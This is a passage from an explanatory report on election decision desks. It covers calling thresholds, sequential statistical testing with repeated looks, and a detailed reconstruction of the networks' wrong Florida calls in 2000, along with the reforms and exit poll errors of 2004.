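This also changes what a published threshold implies. Suppose a desk sets its threshold at 99.5 percent after allowing for the value of waiting. If delay loses a tenth of the benefit, the second formula gives *L* = 19*B*, so the desk is treating a wrong call as 19 times as bad as a correct one is good. The ratio is 199 only if the desk's best alternative is never calling the race.

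Sometimes a desk loses very little by waiting. In the tightest races, Meir reports, AP may ask election officials how many ballots they have left. In the invented race from the previous section, the leader would win if 100,000 votes were outstanding but lose if there were 150,000. A phone call might settle that in minutes, so the desk would need to be extraordinarily confident to skip it.

Waiting for days can do little harm if not much depends on the answer. A week after the 2026 midterms, AP still hadn't called Mississippi's Senate race, in which the Democrat, Scott Colom, was about 2,600 votes ahead. Two important deadlines in the count fell that week, according to Rewind 105.1's *More than a dozen key races remain too early to call* (2026). Democrats were already on track for 54 Senate seats, so an early call would not have shown which party would control the chamber.

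### Checking again after every update

A desk can reassess a race whenever new votes arrive, and it calls the race the first time the evidence seems strong enough. Each reassessment is another chance for a lucky run of returns to push the evidence past the threshold. The desk then makes its call before the next batch arrives, even if that batch would have reduced the lead.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. Suppose two treatments are equally good. A significance test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a difference between them, provided the researchers run it once. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out in 1969 what happens when they repeat the test as results accumulate. The figures for normally distributed results, as given in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, are:

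| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

Ten independent tests would give a 40 percent chance of a false finding, but ten looks at the same growing dataset give 19 percent because each look reuses the earlier data. The chance also rises less when each result is a simple yes or no. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives 23 percent for these results after 100 looks, compared with 37 percent for normally distributed results.

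These numbers don't transfer directly to an election. A count eventually ends, which limits how many times a desk can check the results. Also, a significance level measures how often a test would raise a false alarm if there were no difference, while a desk wants to know how likely the leader is to win given the votes so far. Even so, a desk that has tested its rule at one point in the night can't assume the rule is equally safe after every update.

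The simplest remedy is a stricter test at each look. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that researchers who plan ten looks can keep the overall risk at 5 percent by using a significance level of 1.07 percent at each one, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He also stressed that they should fix the number and timing of the looks in advance, which a decision desk can't do because counties report when they are ready.

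*Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes a more flexible method called alpha spending. Researchers set a total allowance for false findings and decide beforehand how much of it they may use by the time they have a quarter of the data, half of it, and so on. They don't have to fix how many times they will look at the data. A desk could likewise allow itself almost no risk early in the count, when the returns are least representative. Statisticians who reviewed the Florida errors in 2001 asked for sequential rules, which are designed for repeated looks.

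### Wald's test and Ville's inequality

Abraham Wald, a mathematician, designed a test in the 1940s that allows a look after every observation. It compares how well two rival hypotheses explain the data. Suppose a state is either 52 to 48 Democratic or 52 to 48 Republican, and a desk draws ballots at random, one at a time:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. For each Democratic ballot, multiply the ratio by 52/48. For each Republican ballot, multiply it by 48/52.
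3. Call the state for the Democrat if the ratio reaches 199, or for the Republican if it falls to 1/199.
4. Otherwise, draw another ballot.

The limits come from the error rate the desk will accept. For a 0.5 percent risk of error in each direction, Wald's formula gives 0.995/0.005, which is 199. The cost calculation gives the same number because a probability of 99.5 percent is equivalent to odds of 199 to 1.

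In this example, a Democratic ballot and a Republican ballot cancel out, so the rule depends only on the lead. The desk stops when either candidate is 67 ballots ahead, which takes about 1,660 ballots on average. If the state were exactly tied, it would take about 4,500 on average, with no upper limit.

According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used Wald's test for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in clinical trials, possibly because a trial could go on indefinitely if the true effect lay between the two hypotheses.

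Newer methods, called anytime-valid methods, extend Wald's idea. They keep their error guarantee however often people look at the data and whenever they decide to stop. Many of them rest on Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a gambler starts with one dollar, plays only fair games and can't borrow, the chance of ever reaching *c* dollars is at most 1/*c*. The chance of reaching 200 dollars is therefore at most 0.5 percent, even if the gambler plays forever.

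Wald's ratio behaves like the gambler's money. If the state is really 52 to 48 Republican, the average effect of the next ballot is to multiply the ratio by

0.48 × (52/48) + 0.52 × (48/52) = 1

If the Democrat is actually losing, the ratio is therefore a fair game, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. The chance that it will ever reach 200 is then at most 0.5 percent. The ordinary 5 percent test, by contrast, is certain to produce a false finding eventually if researchers keep repeating it without limit as data come in.

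Statisticians have used the same reasoning to build confidence sequences, which are ranges that they update as data arrive. A 95 percent confidence sequence has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true figure at all of its updates. An ordinary 95 percent range has that chance only at one moment chosen in advance. The extra protection makes the ranges wider, so a desk using them would usually call races later.

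All these guarantees hold only if the data arrive the way the test assumes. The example assumed that the desk drew ballots at random. Some election auditors do draw ballots that way, so they can use a version of Wald's test. A decision desk gets whole counties in whatever order officials finish them, so a lead of 67 ballots, or even 67,000, may only reflect which county reported first.

### Does looking often matter if the probability is right?

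Bayesian statisticians start with a probability for each possibility and update it as data arrive. They respond to the problem of repeated looks by arguing that the updated figure, called the posterior probability, means the same thing whenever the desk stops looking.

Suppose the desk in the example initially thought the state was equally likely to be Democratic or Republican. Once the Democrat is 67 ballots ahead, the data are 213 times as likely in a Democratic state as in a Republican one. The probability that the state is Democratic is therefore 213/214, or about 99.5 percent. This probability is the same whether the desk checked after every ballot or has only just looked. The decision to stop depended only on ballots already in the calculation, so it adds no information about who is winning.

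If the desk's assumptions are correct, about one in 200 of these calls will be wrong, however often it checks the count. But suppose the state is really 50.1 to 49.9 Democratic, which the desk had ruled out. If it checked only once, after 1,660 ballots, it would call the race for the Republican about 4 percent of the time and usually make no call. If it checked after every ballot until one candidate led by 67, it would call the race for the Republican 43 percent of the time, each time with a 99.5 percent probability of being right according to its model.

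No competent desk would rule out a near tie, so this example exaggerates the danger. But more realistic models can also be badly overconfident, like the Bayesian one that made 14 wrong calls in Bihar when about one was expected.

The Bayesian argument is correct, but a desk can rely on it only as far as it can trust its model. A model can be well calibrated at 10 p.m. and still be overconfident at the moments when the desk makes its calls, so the desk should test its whole calling rule and not just the model. It should replay past elections, stepping through the updates in their original order, stop at the first one that crosses the threshold, and record whether that call was right.

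### What would it take to check a 0.5 percent error rate?

A desk must make many calls to show that its errors are this rare. A desk with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would have a 5 percent chance of making 598 calls in a row without a mistake. A desk therefore needs about 600 calls without a mistake to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate is below 0.5 percent. With one mistake it needs about 950 calls, and with two it needs about 1,260.

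AP passes this test easily, with two errors in more than 2,500 primaries, but most of those races may have been easy to call. Suppose a desk calls 5,000 races, of which 4,900 are lopsided and 100 are close, and it gets only four wrong, all of them close. Its overall accuracy is 99.92 percent. But in the close races, where the threshold matters, its error rate is 4 percent, eight times what a 99.5 percent standard allows.

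AP's voter survey, VoteCast, shows how errors are concentrated in close races. At 5 p.m. on election day in 2024, before any polls had closed in most states, it showed the right winner in 96 percent of the presidential, Senate and governor's races it covered. AP-NORC's *Assessing AP VoteCast 2024* (2025) reports that every miss was within the margin of sampling error. The 96 percent average therefore understates the survey's reliability in a safe state like Wyoming and overstates it in a state that might go either way.

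A proper check would use only calls made near the threshold, and these are scarce. If a desk made 20 such calls in statewide races every two years, it would need about 60 years to collect 600. By then, voting methods and the desk's models would have changed so much that the early results would be of little use in judging current calls.

A desk could learn more from each election by saving its probability for every race at regular intervals, including races it hasn't called, along with the count and its estimate of the outstanding vote. It could then check its calibration at 90, 95 and 99 percent, where errors are more common and so problems show up sooner. This wouldn't prove that the desk is well calibrated at 99.5 percent, but a desk that is overconfident at 90 percent has little reason to trust its higher figures.

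The records would still contain fewer independent tests than they seem to, because readings from the same race overlap and one mistake can affect several races. If a desk overestimates how many mail ballots officials have counted nationwide, it may misjudge 20 close races for the same reason.

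## What went wrong in Florida in 2000?

On election night in 2000, the television networks called Florida for Al Gore, withdrew the call, called the state for George W. Bush, and withdrew that call too. Florida's 25 electoral votes decided the presidency. Bush's official lead was 537 votes out of about six million, so the evidence available that night could not have justified a call for either man.

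The two mistakes had different causes. The desks called Florida for Gore when officials had counted about 4 percent of the vote, based on an estimate from exit polls and a few sample precincts. They called it for Bush six hours later, when 97 percent of precincts had reported, based on a calculation about the uncounted ballots. Both times the networks relied on numbers from Voter News Service (VNS), which they owned jointly with AP.

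### The night by the clock

*How They Blew It* (Shepard, 2001) gives the fullest account of the timing. ABC's statement in *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2001) adds some details. All times are Eastern.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 p.m. | Polls close in most of Florida. The Panhandle, which is on Central time, votes for another hour. |
| 7:49 | NBC calls Florida for Gore. |
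| 7:50 | CBS makes the same call. |
| 7:52–7:55 | VNS, Fox, AP and CNN follow. |
| 8:02 | ABC television follows. |
| 9:07 | A data-entry error gives Gore almost 39,000 extra votes in Duval County. |
| 9:38 | VNS has corrected the Duval figure. |
| 9:54 | CBS withdraws the Gore call. |
| About 10:00 | ABC and AP withdraw it. |
| 10:16 | VNS withdraws it. Only NBC has still to do so. |
| 2:08 a.m. | An error from Volusia County enters the VNS count and inflates Bush's lead. |
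| 2:16 | Fox calls Florida, and the presidency, for Bush. |
| 2:17–2:20 | CBS, NBC, CNN and ABC follow. AP and VNS do not. |
| 3:11 | AP warns its customers that the outcome is still uncertain. |
| About 4:00 | The networks withdraw the Bush call. |

### The call for Gore

At about 7:45 p.m., the exit poll had Gore 6.6 points ahead. The desks would not call a close state from a survey alone, so they waited for real votes from the sample precincts. As these arrived, the estimated lead was 5.4 points. The VNS screen showed a score comparing the lead with its margin of error. VNS required a score of at least 2.6 for a call. Gore's score was 3.2, and the status line on the screen read "Call".

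These figures were based on very little evidence. Warren Mitofsky, who ran a joint desk for CBS and CNN, had votes from only 12 sample precincts and interviews from 38 of the 45 precincts where VNS was conducting exit polls. Konner notes in *The Case for Caution* that Bush was 6 points ahead in the raw count at the time. The desks had good reason to discount such an early lead, but their own estimate also depended on early precincts.

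VNS's editorial director, Murray Edelman, thought the biggest problem was the absentee vote, which VNS had to estimate separately from its exit polls. It surveyed absentee voters by telephone in California, Oregon and Washington but not in Florida, largely because of the cost. According to CBS News' *More Money Would Have Helped*, an account of VNS's internal report, VNS expected absentee ballots to make up 7.2 percent of the Florida vote, but they made up 12 percent. It expected them to favour Bush by 22.4 points more than the election-day vote did, and the actual difference was 23.7 points.

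If those differences refer to the margin between the candidates, absentee ballots should have reduced Gore's statewide lead by about 2.8 points (12 percent of 23.7). VNS allowed for only 1.6 points (7.2 percent of 22.4), so this mistake added about 1.2 points to his estimated lead. Konner gives the forecasts as 7.5 percent and 15.3 points instead, which would make the error about 1.7 points.

VNS's software also chose a poor past race for its ratio estimator, the 1998 governor's race, which Bush's brother Jeb had won. Paul Biemer, a statistician who reviewed VNS's methods, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that using the 1996 presidential race would have produced a very different estimate and no call for Gore. He suggested comparing the returns with several past races to see how much the estimate changed. If it changed a lot, the desk would know that the lead depended on an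 arbitrary choice of race.

The sample size made this worse. A ratio estimator can be biased as well as imprecise when the sample is small, and Biemer thought 45 exit-poll precincts were too few. Doubling the number would have reduced that bias but roughly doubled the cost of the fieldwork.

VNS had a safeguard against a bad exit poll. When a precinct reported real votes, the system compared them with the interviews from the same place. In Florida, this check was misleading because the first few precincts to report were not typical. They suggested that the exit poll had *understated* Gore's support, which made Mitofsky more confident in the call. But according to Konner, the exit poll in Tampa was off by 16 percent in Gore's favour, and the real Tampa vote had not arrived when the desks made the call.

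ABC later found that the exit poll had overstated Gore's lead, and the statisticians who examined VNS listed bias in the exit-poll estimate among the four main sources of error that night. These reviews contradict Shepard's report, written within weeks of the election, that experts agreed the exit polls were not biased.

It is less clear how much damage nonresponse did. In the average state, 49 percent of the voters selected for the exit poll refused to take part or left before an interviewer could reach them. This biases the result only if they voted differently from the people who answered. Biemer said nonresponse was "not a big factor" in Florida, and Konner found no clear evidence that it had played a large part. Another weakness of Florida's exit poll was that voters told interviewers how they thought they had voted. Some had misread a confusing ballot or failed to punch it properly,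 so their votes went to someone else or didn't count.

ABC concluded that it probably would not have called Florida for Gore if VNS had avoided any one of three errors: the misleading check on the exit poll, the faulty absentee estimate or the poor choice of past race.

### How could a reading above 99.5 percent be wrong?

Gore's score of 3.2 was apparently his estimated lead divided by its standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically miss because of sampling chance. With a lead of 5.4 points, that implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If sampling chance were the only source of error, a score of 2.6 would mean that Gore had about a 99.5 percent chance of being ahead, and a score of 3.2 would mean about 99.9 percent, with about a one in 1,500 chance of a wrong call.

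More likely, the calculation left out most of the possible sources of error. The standard error measured how much the estimate would vary if VNS had picked different precincts and voters. It didn't cover the guess about absentee ballots, the choice of past race, or differences between the people who answered the exit poll and those who refused. The desks thought they were accepting a one-in-200 risk of a wrong call, but Konner writes that this figure reflected little more than sampling error.

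The omitted errors could do harm in two ways. They could push the estimate in one direction, so that Gore's true lead was smaller than it appeared. They could also make the estimate less reliable in both directions, so that a 5.4-point lead meant less than it seemed to. These invented adjustments show how much difference each would make:

| Assumption | Lead, in points | Typical error, in points | Score | Chance that Gore is ahead |
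|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only, as on the screen | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 99.9% |
| Absentee mistake corrected (1.2 points) | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 99.4% |
| Lead overstated by 3 points | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 92% |
| Typical error three times as large | 5.4 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 86% |

Gore's estimated lead was only about one point above the minimum for a call, although it looked overwhelming. With a standard error of 1.7 points, that minimum was 4.4 points, and correcting the absentee estimate alone would have put Gore just below it.

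Christopher Achen, a political scientist working for ABC that night, made a similar adjustment before the call. He had spent four days studying why VNS had picked the wrong winner in New Hampshire's 1996 Senate race, when the exit poll was badly wrong, and had devised a rule of thumb to help ABC avoid the same mistake. At about 7:30 p.m. he noticed that Gore was doing better in the exit poll than VNS had predicted. This worried him because exit polls tend to overstate support for Democrats and did not cover roughly 600,000 absentee voters. He put Gore's chance of winning at about 85 percent, close to the last row of the table. Shepard reports that Achen advised ABC to wait.

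VNS's owners hired the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), a nonprofit research organisation in North Carolina, to find out what had gone wrong. Fox had threatened to leave the pool unless it got an "adequate explanation", according to Biemer, Folsom and colleagues (2003) in *An evaluation of procedures and operations used by the Voter News Service*.

RTI's team of six had no previous connection with VNS and judged most of its methods sound. But Biemer told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the screens understated the total error, so the risk of a wrong call in a close race could be much higher than an analyst would think, even after reading the screen correctly. The screens also showed so much complicated information that many analysts might misread them.

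RTI also criticised VNS's rule for deciding when to call a race. VNS compared the score with a fixed threshold, even though analysts checked it repeatedly as new data arrived. RTI recommended a simpler screen and a sequential rule, which accounts for repeated checks. A sequential rule would have reduced the risk of a wrong call based on a chance run of early precincts, but it wouldn't have corrected the absentee estimate or the choice of past race for comparison.

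For its review, RTI relied mainly on VNS's own documents and a two-day meeting with its staff. It couldn't analyse other states because their data didn't arrive in time, and it didn't study how the networks' desks used the screens.

### Why the withdrawal took two hours

Gore's lead began to shrink within ten minutes of ABC's call, according to Shepard. Desks normally stop watching a race once they have called it, because dozens of others need their attention. Kenneth Goldstein, who was working with Achen and had also advised against the call, checked Florida again anyway and saw the county returns moving toward Bush.

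The Duval County error then hid the problem. At 9:07 p.m. a VNS operator typed an extra digit, which turned Gore's 4,302 votes there into 43,023. Goldstein noticed the error because Gore was surging in Duval while the Republican candidate for the Senate was also gaining, and the two don't usually happen together. Mitofsky and his partner, Joe Lenski, saw that Gore had 98 percent of the county's vote and telephoned Edelman.

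Louis Boccardi, AP's president, testified that AP might have withdrawn its call sooner without this error, which he blamed on Florida officials, not on VNS. VNS's computer kept projecting a Gore victory until someone corrected the figure. But the bad figure was in the system for about half an hour, so it can't explain most of the delay in withdrawing the call, or the original call, which came more than an hour before the error.

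The record of these hours is patchy because VNS saved its main screens only at 10 and 40 minutes past each hour. ABC's reviewers found that the models still supported the Gore call at 9:10, but the Duval error three minutes earlier may have contributed to that result.

### The call for Bush

By 1 a.m. it was clear that whoever won Florida would become president. At 2:05 VNS had Bush ahead by 29,386 votes, and five minutes later his lead was 51,433. An error from Volusia County caused most of this jump.

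The trouble had started in a precinct with 585 registered voters, where a faulty memory card recorded about minus 16,000 votes for Gore. County officials loaded the card at 10:02 p.m. and knew by 10:30 that something was wrong, but they didn't find the precinct until they printed the results at 1:24 a.m. VNS entered the bad total at 2:08, more than 40 minutes later, and Gore's count in the county fell from 82,619 to 72,152. Candidates rarely lose votes during a count, and VNS required a manager to approve any drop of 10,000 or more, but the figure went through anyway.

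VNS also underestimated the outstanding vote. It believed that 179,713 ballots remained, but more than 359,000 came in afterwards. Boccardi attributed the error to turnout being higher than VNS had forecast.

Gore's required share depended on both numbers. The true lead was about 30,000, according to Mitofsky:

| Figures used | Bush's lead | Outstanding vote | Gore's required share |
|---|---|---|---|
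| As on the screen | 51,433 | 179,713 | 64% |
| Volusia error removed | 30,000 | 179,713 | 58% |
| Outstanding vote corrected | 51,433 | 359,000 | 57% |
| Both corrected | 30,000 | 359,000 | 54% |

ABC's own figure was just over 63 percent, perhaps because it allowed for votes for minor candidates.

Mitofsky knew that the missing votes were in Democratic areas and expected Bush's lead to shrink, but he still thought the call was easy. "You can't make up 50,000 out of 180,000," he said in an account that Carolina Data Desk carries. VNS's model projected that the lead would fall by about 30,000, which would have required Gore to win 58 percent of the 180,000 missing votes. He seemed to need 64 percent to overcome a lead of 50,000. Without the Volusia error, however, Bush's lead would have been only about 30,000, and the model would have projected a tie.

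Bush's lead later fell to roughly 2,000 votes. If about 359,000 votes were outstanding when he led by 30,000, Gore won just under 54 percent of them, almost the share he needed to catch up. Mitofsky said he would never have made the call if he had known how many ballots were left.

The required-share formula was simple and correct, but the desks put two wrong numbers into it, and both errors made Bush's lead look safer. Neither number had a margin of error. If a desk had doubled its estimate of the outstanding vote, the share Gore needed would have dropped from 64 to 57 percent, close to what VNS's model already predicted he would win.

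At ABC, Achen again thought the call was too soon. He couldn't be sure from the model that officials had counted the absentee ballots, and he expected errors in the totals at the end of a long night. He didn't press the point. By the time the networks withdrew the call, Gore had telephoned Bush to concede and then taken the concession back.

### Why AP refused

AP, like everyone else, had called Florida for Gore. Its editors expected a very close race and were suspicious when the exit poll showed Gore more than 6 points ahead, so they waited until the first real votes from sample precincts seemed to confirm his lead. But VNS supplied both the exit poll and the sample precinct votes. AP ran no exit poll of its own and had few votes to count yet.

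By 2 a.m. AP had its own count, which in Florida was ahead of both VNS's and the state's website. AP's count showed Bush's lead falling quickly while VNS's showed it growing:

| Time | Bush's lead in AP's count |
|---|---|
| 1:47 a.m. | 56,486 |
| 2:16 | 30,513 |
| 2:30 | 19,000 |
| 3:11 | About 6,000 |

These are Shepard's figures. Boccardi's testimony has the lead falling even faster, to less than 16,000 by about 2:15.

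The Volusia error affected AP less because its totals from other counties were more up to date. Its staff could tell something was wrong in Volusia, but not how large the error was. They also knew where the outstanding votes were. Will Lester, who had worked on AP's coverage of Florida elections for 11 years, pointed out that Broward and Palm Beach, two large Democratic counties, could still wipe out Bush's lead. When Sandy Johnson, the Washington bureau chief, asked him whether AP could call the race, he said no.

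AP's decision was right even if its figures were imperfect. If only 180,000 votes were left, as VNS estimated, Gore needed about 58 percent of them to overcome Bush's lead of 30,513, which was plausible in those counties.

AP's staff held off on declaring a winner despite great pressure. Newspapers were at their final deadlines, and dozens of editors called to ask why. Boccardi phoned the Washington team himself at 2:30. Jonathan Wolman, the executive editor, wondered whether the earlier mistake had made his colleagues too cautious.

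AP's refusal is explained mainly by the independent evidence it now had, rather than by stricter principles than the networks', since its principles hadn't prevented the Gore call a few hours earlier. The networks could have had that evidence too, because AP sold a special election-night wire with up to a dozen updates an hour, but none of them subscribed. Lenski recalled looking up AP's totals on Yahoo at 3 a.m.

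ABC had thought that VNS's models already used AP's count as a check, but learned afterwards that they didn't. Next TV's *Coulda, shoulda* reports that a malfunction had reduced VNS's ability to compare its numbers with AP's. The networks' decision desks relied on this safeguard without noticing that it wasn't working.

### Competition and overconfidence

CNN asked three outside journalists, Joan Konner, James Risser and Ben Wattenberg, to investigate its coverage. They wrote that the networks had "staged a collective drag race on the crowded highway of democracy". PBS NewsHour's *Election Night Errors* (2001) lists haste and excessive faith in experts and polls among the journalists' main criticisms. Konner told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the networks had built a "speed trap", in which rival desks received identical data at the same time and could compete only on speed.

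CBS's own report put more weight on overconfidence. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communications scholar who helped write it, said the underlying problem was too much trust in the system meant to protect viewers from errors. The CBS desk worked three floors from the studio and used only VNS's numbers, so it missed what reporters were learning about the count in Florida.

The members of CNN's decision team denied rushing. Konner largely discounted their denial, partly because the networks' calls came so close together. But desks that watch the same screen and use similar thresholds will tend to call a race at about the same time even if they ignore each other. Mitofsky insisted that he would have called Florida for Bush without hearing anyone else's call, which is believable given the numbers on his screen.

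ABC's call is much better evidence that competition mattered. Achen and Goldstein advised against calling Florida for Gore, and Paul Freedman, a political scientist at ABC's headquarters, also thought it was too early. The data had hardly changed by 8 p.m., but every other network had made the call, and ABC made it two minutes later. David Westin, the president of ABC News, told Congress that the pressure is considerable when four competitors have named the next president and you haven't.

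Competition and overconfidence therefore explain different parts of the failure. Bad data and an understated margin of error made the calls look safe. Competition made it harder for doubters to prevail and gave everyone a reason not to take ten minutes to check.

The desks' past success, much of it in easy races, probably encouraged their overconfidence. Edelman counted only six errors in about 2,000 races called with these models.

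### Was the supplier or the networks to blame?

The question divided the congressional hearing in February 2001. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, argued that VNS had misled the networks. He said their news directors couldn't be expected to know that its figures were less certain than they looked. Under his questioning, Biemer agreed that the screens would mislead anyone who relied on them alone. But he wouldn't say that this cleared the networks of blame, because he didn't know what other information their decision desks had.

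Wattenberg found the distinction "bizarre", since the networks owned VNS. They also set its budget. VNS complained in an internal report that tight funding had made its work far harder, and it had saved money by not surveying Florida's absentee voters. Westin accepted Wattenberg's point and said ABC was as responsible for VNS's work as if its own staff had done it. CBS News' *Election Night* reports that CBS also accepted final responsibility for its calls, while insisting that VNS be fixed or replaced.

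The two calls went wrong for different reasons. VNS deserves much of the blame for the Gore call, because its data, model and threshold all supported a call and it made the same call itself. But the desks had some warning, since VNS had sent them memos and spreadsheets about absentee voting before the election. Achen also showed that an analyst looking at the same screen could reach a more cautious conclusion.

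The networks bear more of the responsibility for the Bush call than VNS does. VNS supplied two badly wrong numbers, but it never called the state for Bush. Edelman complained that the networks had gone ahead without consulting VNS, but NBC had consulted it. Sheldon Gawiser, who ran NBC's desk, was on the phone to Edelman and repeatedly asked why NBC couldn't make the call. When Edelman gave him no reason, Gawiser decided to judge the race for himself. He treated the lack of an objection as support for a call, but Edelman might not have known whether the numbers were right.

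Sharing one exit poll operation made this kind of gap more likely. Philip Meyer, a journalism professor, had warned about pooling exit polls in 1991: "if everybody's responsible, then nobody's responsible". When the networks ran separate polls, they sometimes got different answers, which was embarrassing but showed how fragile the estimates were.

### Was there political bias?

RTI, the CNN panel and the internal investigations at ABC, CBS and NBC all rejected the charge that the networks were intentionally biased. Billy Tauzin, the Republican who chaired the hearing, had accused the networks of delaying calls in states that Bush won, but he told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that its own staff had found no evidence of intentional bias either.

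The exit polls did lean toward Gore. Tauzin's staff found that they had overstated his support in 34 states and Bush's in 15. In a memo, Mitofsky and Lenski counted 22 states where the polls overstated Gore's support, nine where they overstated Bush's, and ten where they matched the result. RTI called this a statistical bias, meaning an error that tends to go in one direction whether or not anyone intends it. One possible cause is that Democrats were more willing to be interviewed.

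CBS went further and said there was no unintentional bias in the timing of its calls. That claim is harder to be sure of, because a poll that overstates Democratic support can make Democratic states look safe sooner unless the desk fully corrects for the error. But a delay in calling a state isn't by itself evidence of bias. ABC pointed out that a desk can call a state only when the lead is large compared with the margin of error at that moment, so the timing depends on how quickly the state reports its votes as well as on who is winning.

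Democrats were suspicious too, because Fox was the first network to call Florida for Bush, and John Ellis, the analyst who recommended the call there, was Bush's first cousin. Ellis had an obvious conflict of interest, but the numbers on the VNS screen were enough to explain the decision. Fox had also called Florida for Gore earlier in the evening, and analysts at the other networks saw the same Bush lead of 51,433 votes.

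## What did the desks change after 2000, and did it work?

The networks stopped calling states where people were still voting, demanded more evidence in close races and paid for surveys of voters whom exit polls miss. They haven't had another failure like Florida in 2000. But wrong calls were rare before 2000 too, so a clean record is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Calls that nearly went wrong are more useful evidence, and the best known is the Arizona call in 2020.

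### Which reforms did they adopt?

CBS spent five weeks reviewing its coverage and announced more than a dozen changes, according to PBS NewsHour's *Election Coverage Re-Examined* (2001). It would wait until all the polls in a state had closed, set a higher standard of certainty for close races and disclose more about how projections work. ABC planned similar changes, and NBC's review concluded that "Being right, not first, is what matters". Outside reviewers asked for more:

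| Fault in 2000 | Proposed remedy | What the desks did |
|---|---|---|
| Networks called Florida while the Panhandle was voting | Wait for the last poll closing in the state | ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN and AP adopted this |
| An early estimate made a tied race look safe | Require more evidence in close races | CBS promised this in 2001, and the networks' pool had a similar rule by 2004 |
| VNS didn't survey Florida's absentee voters | Survey absentee voters by telephone | The new pool surveyed them in 13 states in 2004 |
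| The networks didn't use AP's separate count | Check returns against a second count | The desks did this only in part |
| Rivals' calls made it harder for doubters to prevail | Keep news of those calls from the analysts | ABC promised this, but outsiders can't easily check it |
| Screens understated the total error | Show more of the error and allow for repeated looks | RTI recommended this, but the 2004 threshold still covered only sampling error |
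| Exit polls contributed to a wrong call | Stop calling races from exit polls | CNN's outside panel recommended this, but the networks still use them in lopsided races |

The poll-closing rule would not have prevented the mistake in Florida. It would have blocked the calls for Gore made between 7:49 and 7:55 p.m., but ABC made the same call at 8:02, two minutes after the Panhandle's polls closed, on almost the same evidence.

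A tougher standard for close races helps only if the desk knows the race is close. Florida didn't look close on the VNS screen, which showed Gore 5.4 points ahead. A desk needs evidence from outside that night's data, such as pre-election polls, to recognise that a race like this is close.

Analysts also need protection from rivals' calls but not from their own newsroom. The CBS desk in 2000 was already too cut off from its reporters, and moving it further away would have made that problem worse.

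### The exit polls of 2004

The new system's first presidential election was in 2004. The networks and AP had hired two firms to build it, one run by Warren Mitofsky, who had led the CBS and CNN desk in 2000. The exit polls were wrong again that year by more than usual.

The 2004 national exit poll had John Kerry ahead of George W. Bush by 51 percent to 48, but Bush won the popular vote by 2.5 points. The poll therefore missed the margin by 5.5 points, according to Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International's *Evaluation of Edison/Mitofsky Election System 2004* (2005). The state polls overstated Kerry's margin by an average of 5.0 points. They overstated it by more than one standard error in 26 of 50 contests, and overstated Bush's by that much in four. Sampling error alone should produce about eight misses of that size in each direction.

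The pollsters attributed most of the error to Kerry voters being more willing to fill in the questionnaire. They couldn't fully explain why, but they found several conditions that seemed to make the error worse. Officials made more than twice as many interviewers stand over 50 feet from the polling place as in 2000. At that distance, fewer voters responded and the results were less accurate. Bad weather also lowered response rates in some places. The errors varied with the interviewer's age and with how small a share of a polling place's voters the interviewer approached.

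Nevertheless, the pool projected no wrong winners in its 120 races. Results from four states help to explain why:

| State | Exit poll lead | Standard error, in points | Score | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Kerry by 23.6 | 5.7 | 4.1 | Kerry by 7.6 |
| Minnesota | Kerry by 14.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | Kerry by 3.5 |
| Florida | Bush by 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | Bush by 5.0 |
| Iowa | Kerry by 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | Bush by 0.7 |

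The score is the lead divided by its standard error, and a call still required at least 2.6. Iowa's poll had the wrong candidate ahead, but its score was far too low for a call. Minnesota is more worrying because its score was well above 2.6 even though the poll had missed the margin by 10.8 points. If Bush had won the state by one point, the same error would have put Kerry 9.8 points ahead with a score of 2.7, and the basic test would have supported a call for the wrong candidate.

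The pool had other safeguards by then. A score of 2.6 was the first of several requirements, and members did not project close races until officials had counted a significant number of votes. The pollsters also compared the exit polls with estimates from before the election. At 4:30 p.m. they warned the decision teams to expect large errors in nine states, and named Minnesota as one of seven where the polls probably overstated Kerry's support. Florida's analysts had needed this kind of outside evidence four years earlier. But the pollsters didn't pass the warning on to the other news organisations that bought their data, and they later called this a mistake.

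The threshold still had the weakness RTI had identified. According to the pollsters' glossary, a score of 2.6 means a 99.5 percent chance that the leader has won, but this figure covers only sampling error. The required score did rise in states with 40 or fewer sample precincts. With 12 precincts, as Mitofsky had in Florida, the standard correction for small samples raises it to about 3.1, which Gore's score of 3.2 would still have passed.

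In 2004 the networks were more cautious in their calls than in their commentary. They had promised not to reveal the early exit polls, but the Los Angeles Times' *News Networks Call Election Results With Caution* describes analysts who seemed influenced by the encouraging numbers for Kerry. The pool's members later decided to withhold exit poll data even from their own organisations until 6 p.m. On election night, ABC waited until about 11:40 p.m. Eastern to call Florida for Bush, who had led there all night and won by 5 points. In 2000 the networks had called the state before 8 p.m. on an estimated lead of about the same size.

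### Do desks still follow each other?

Pew Research Center's *We're Ready to Project …* records when five networks projected that Democrats would take control of the House of Representatives in 2006. NBC was first at 10:57 p.m., followed by ABC at 10:58, CNN at 11:08, CBS at 11:09 and Fox at 11:18. NBC was due to hand its East Coast coverage over to local stations at 11 p.m., which gave it a reason to hurry unrelated to the votes. But it did give its forecast of 231 Democratic seats a margin of error of plus or minus ten.

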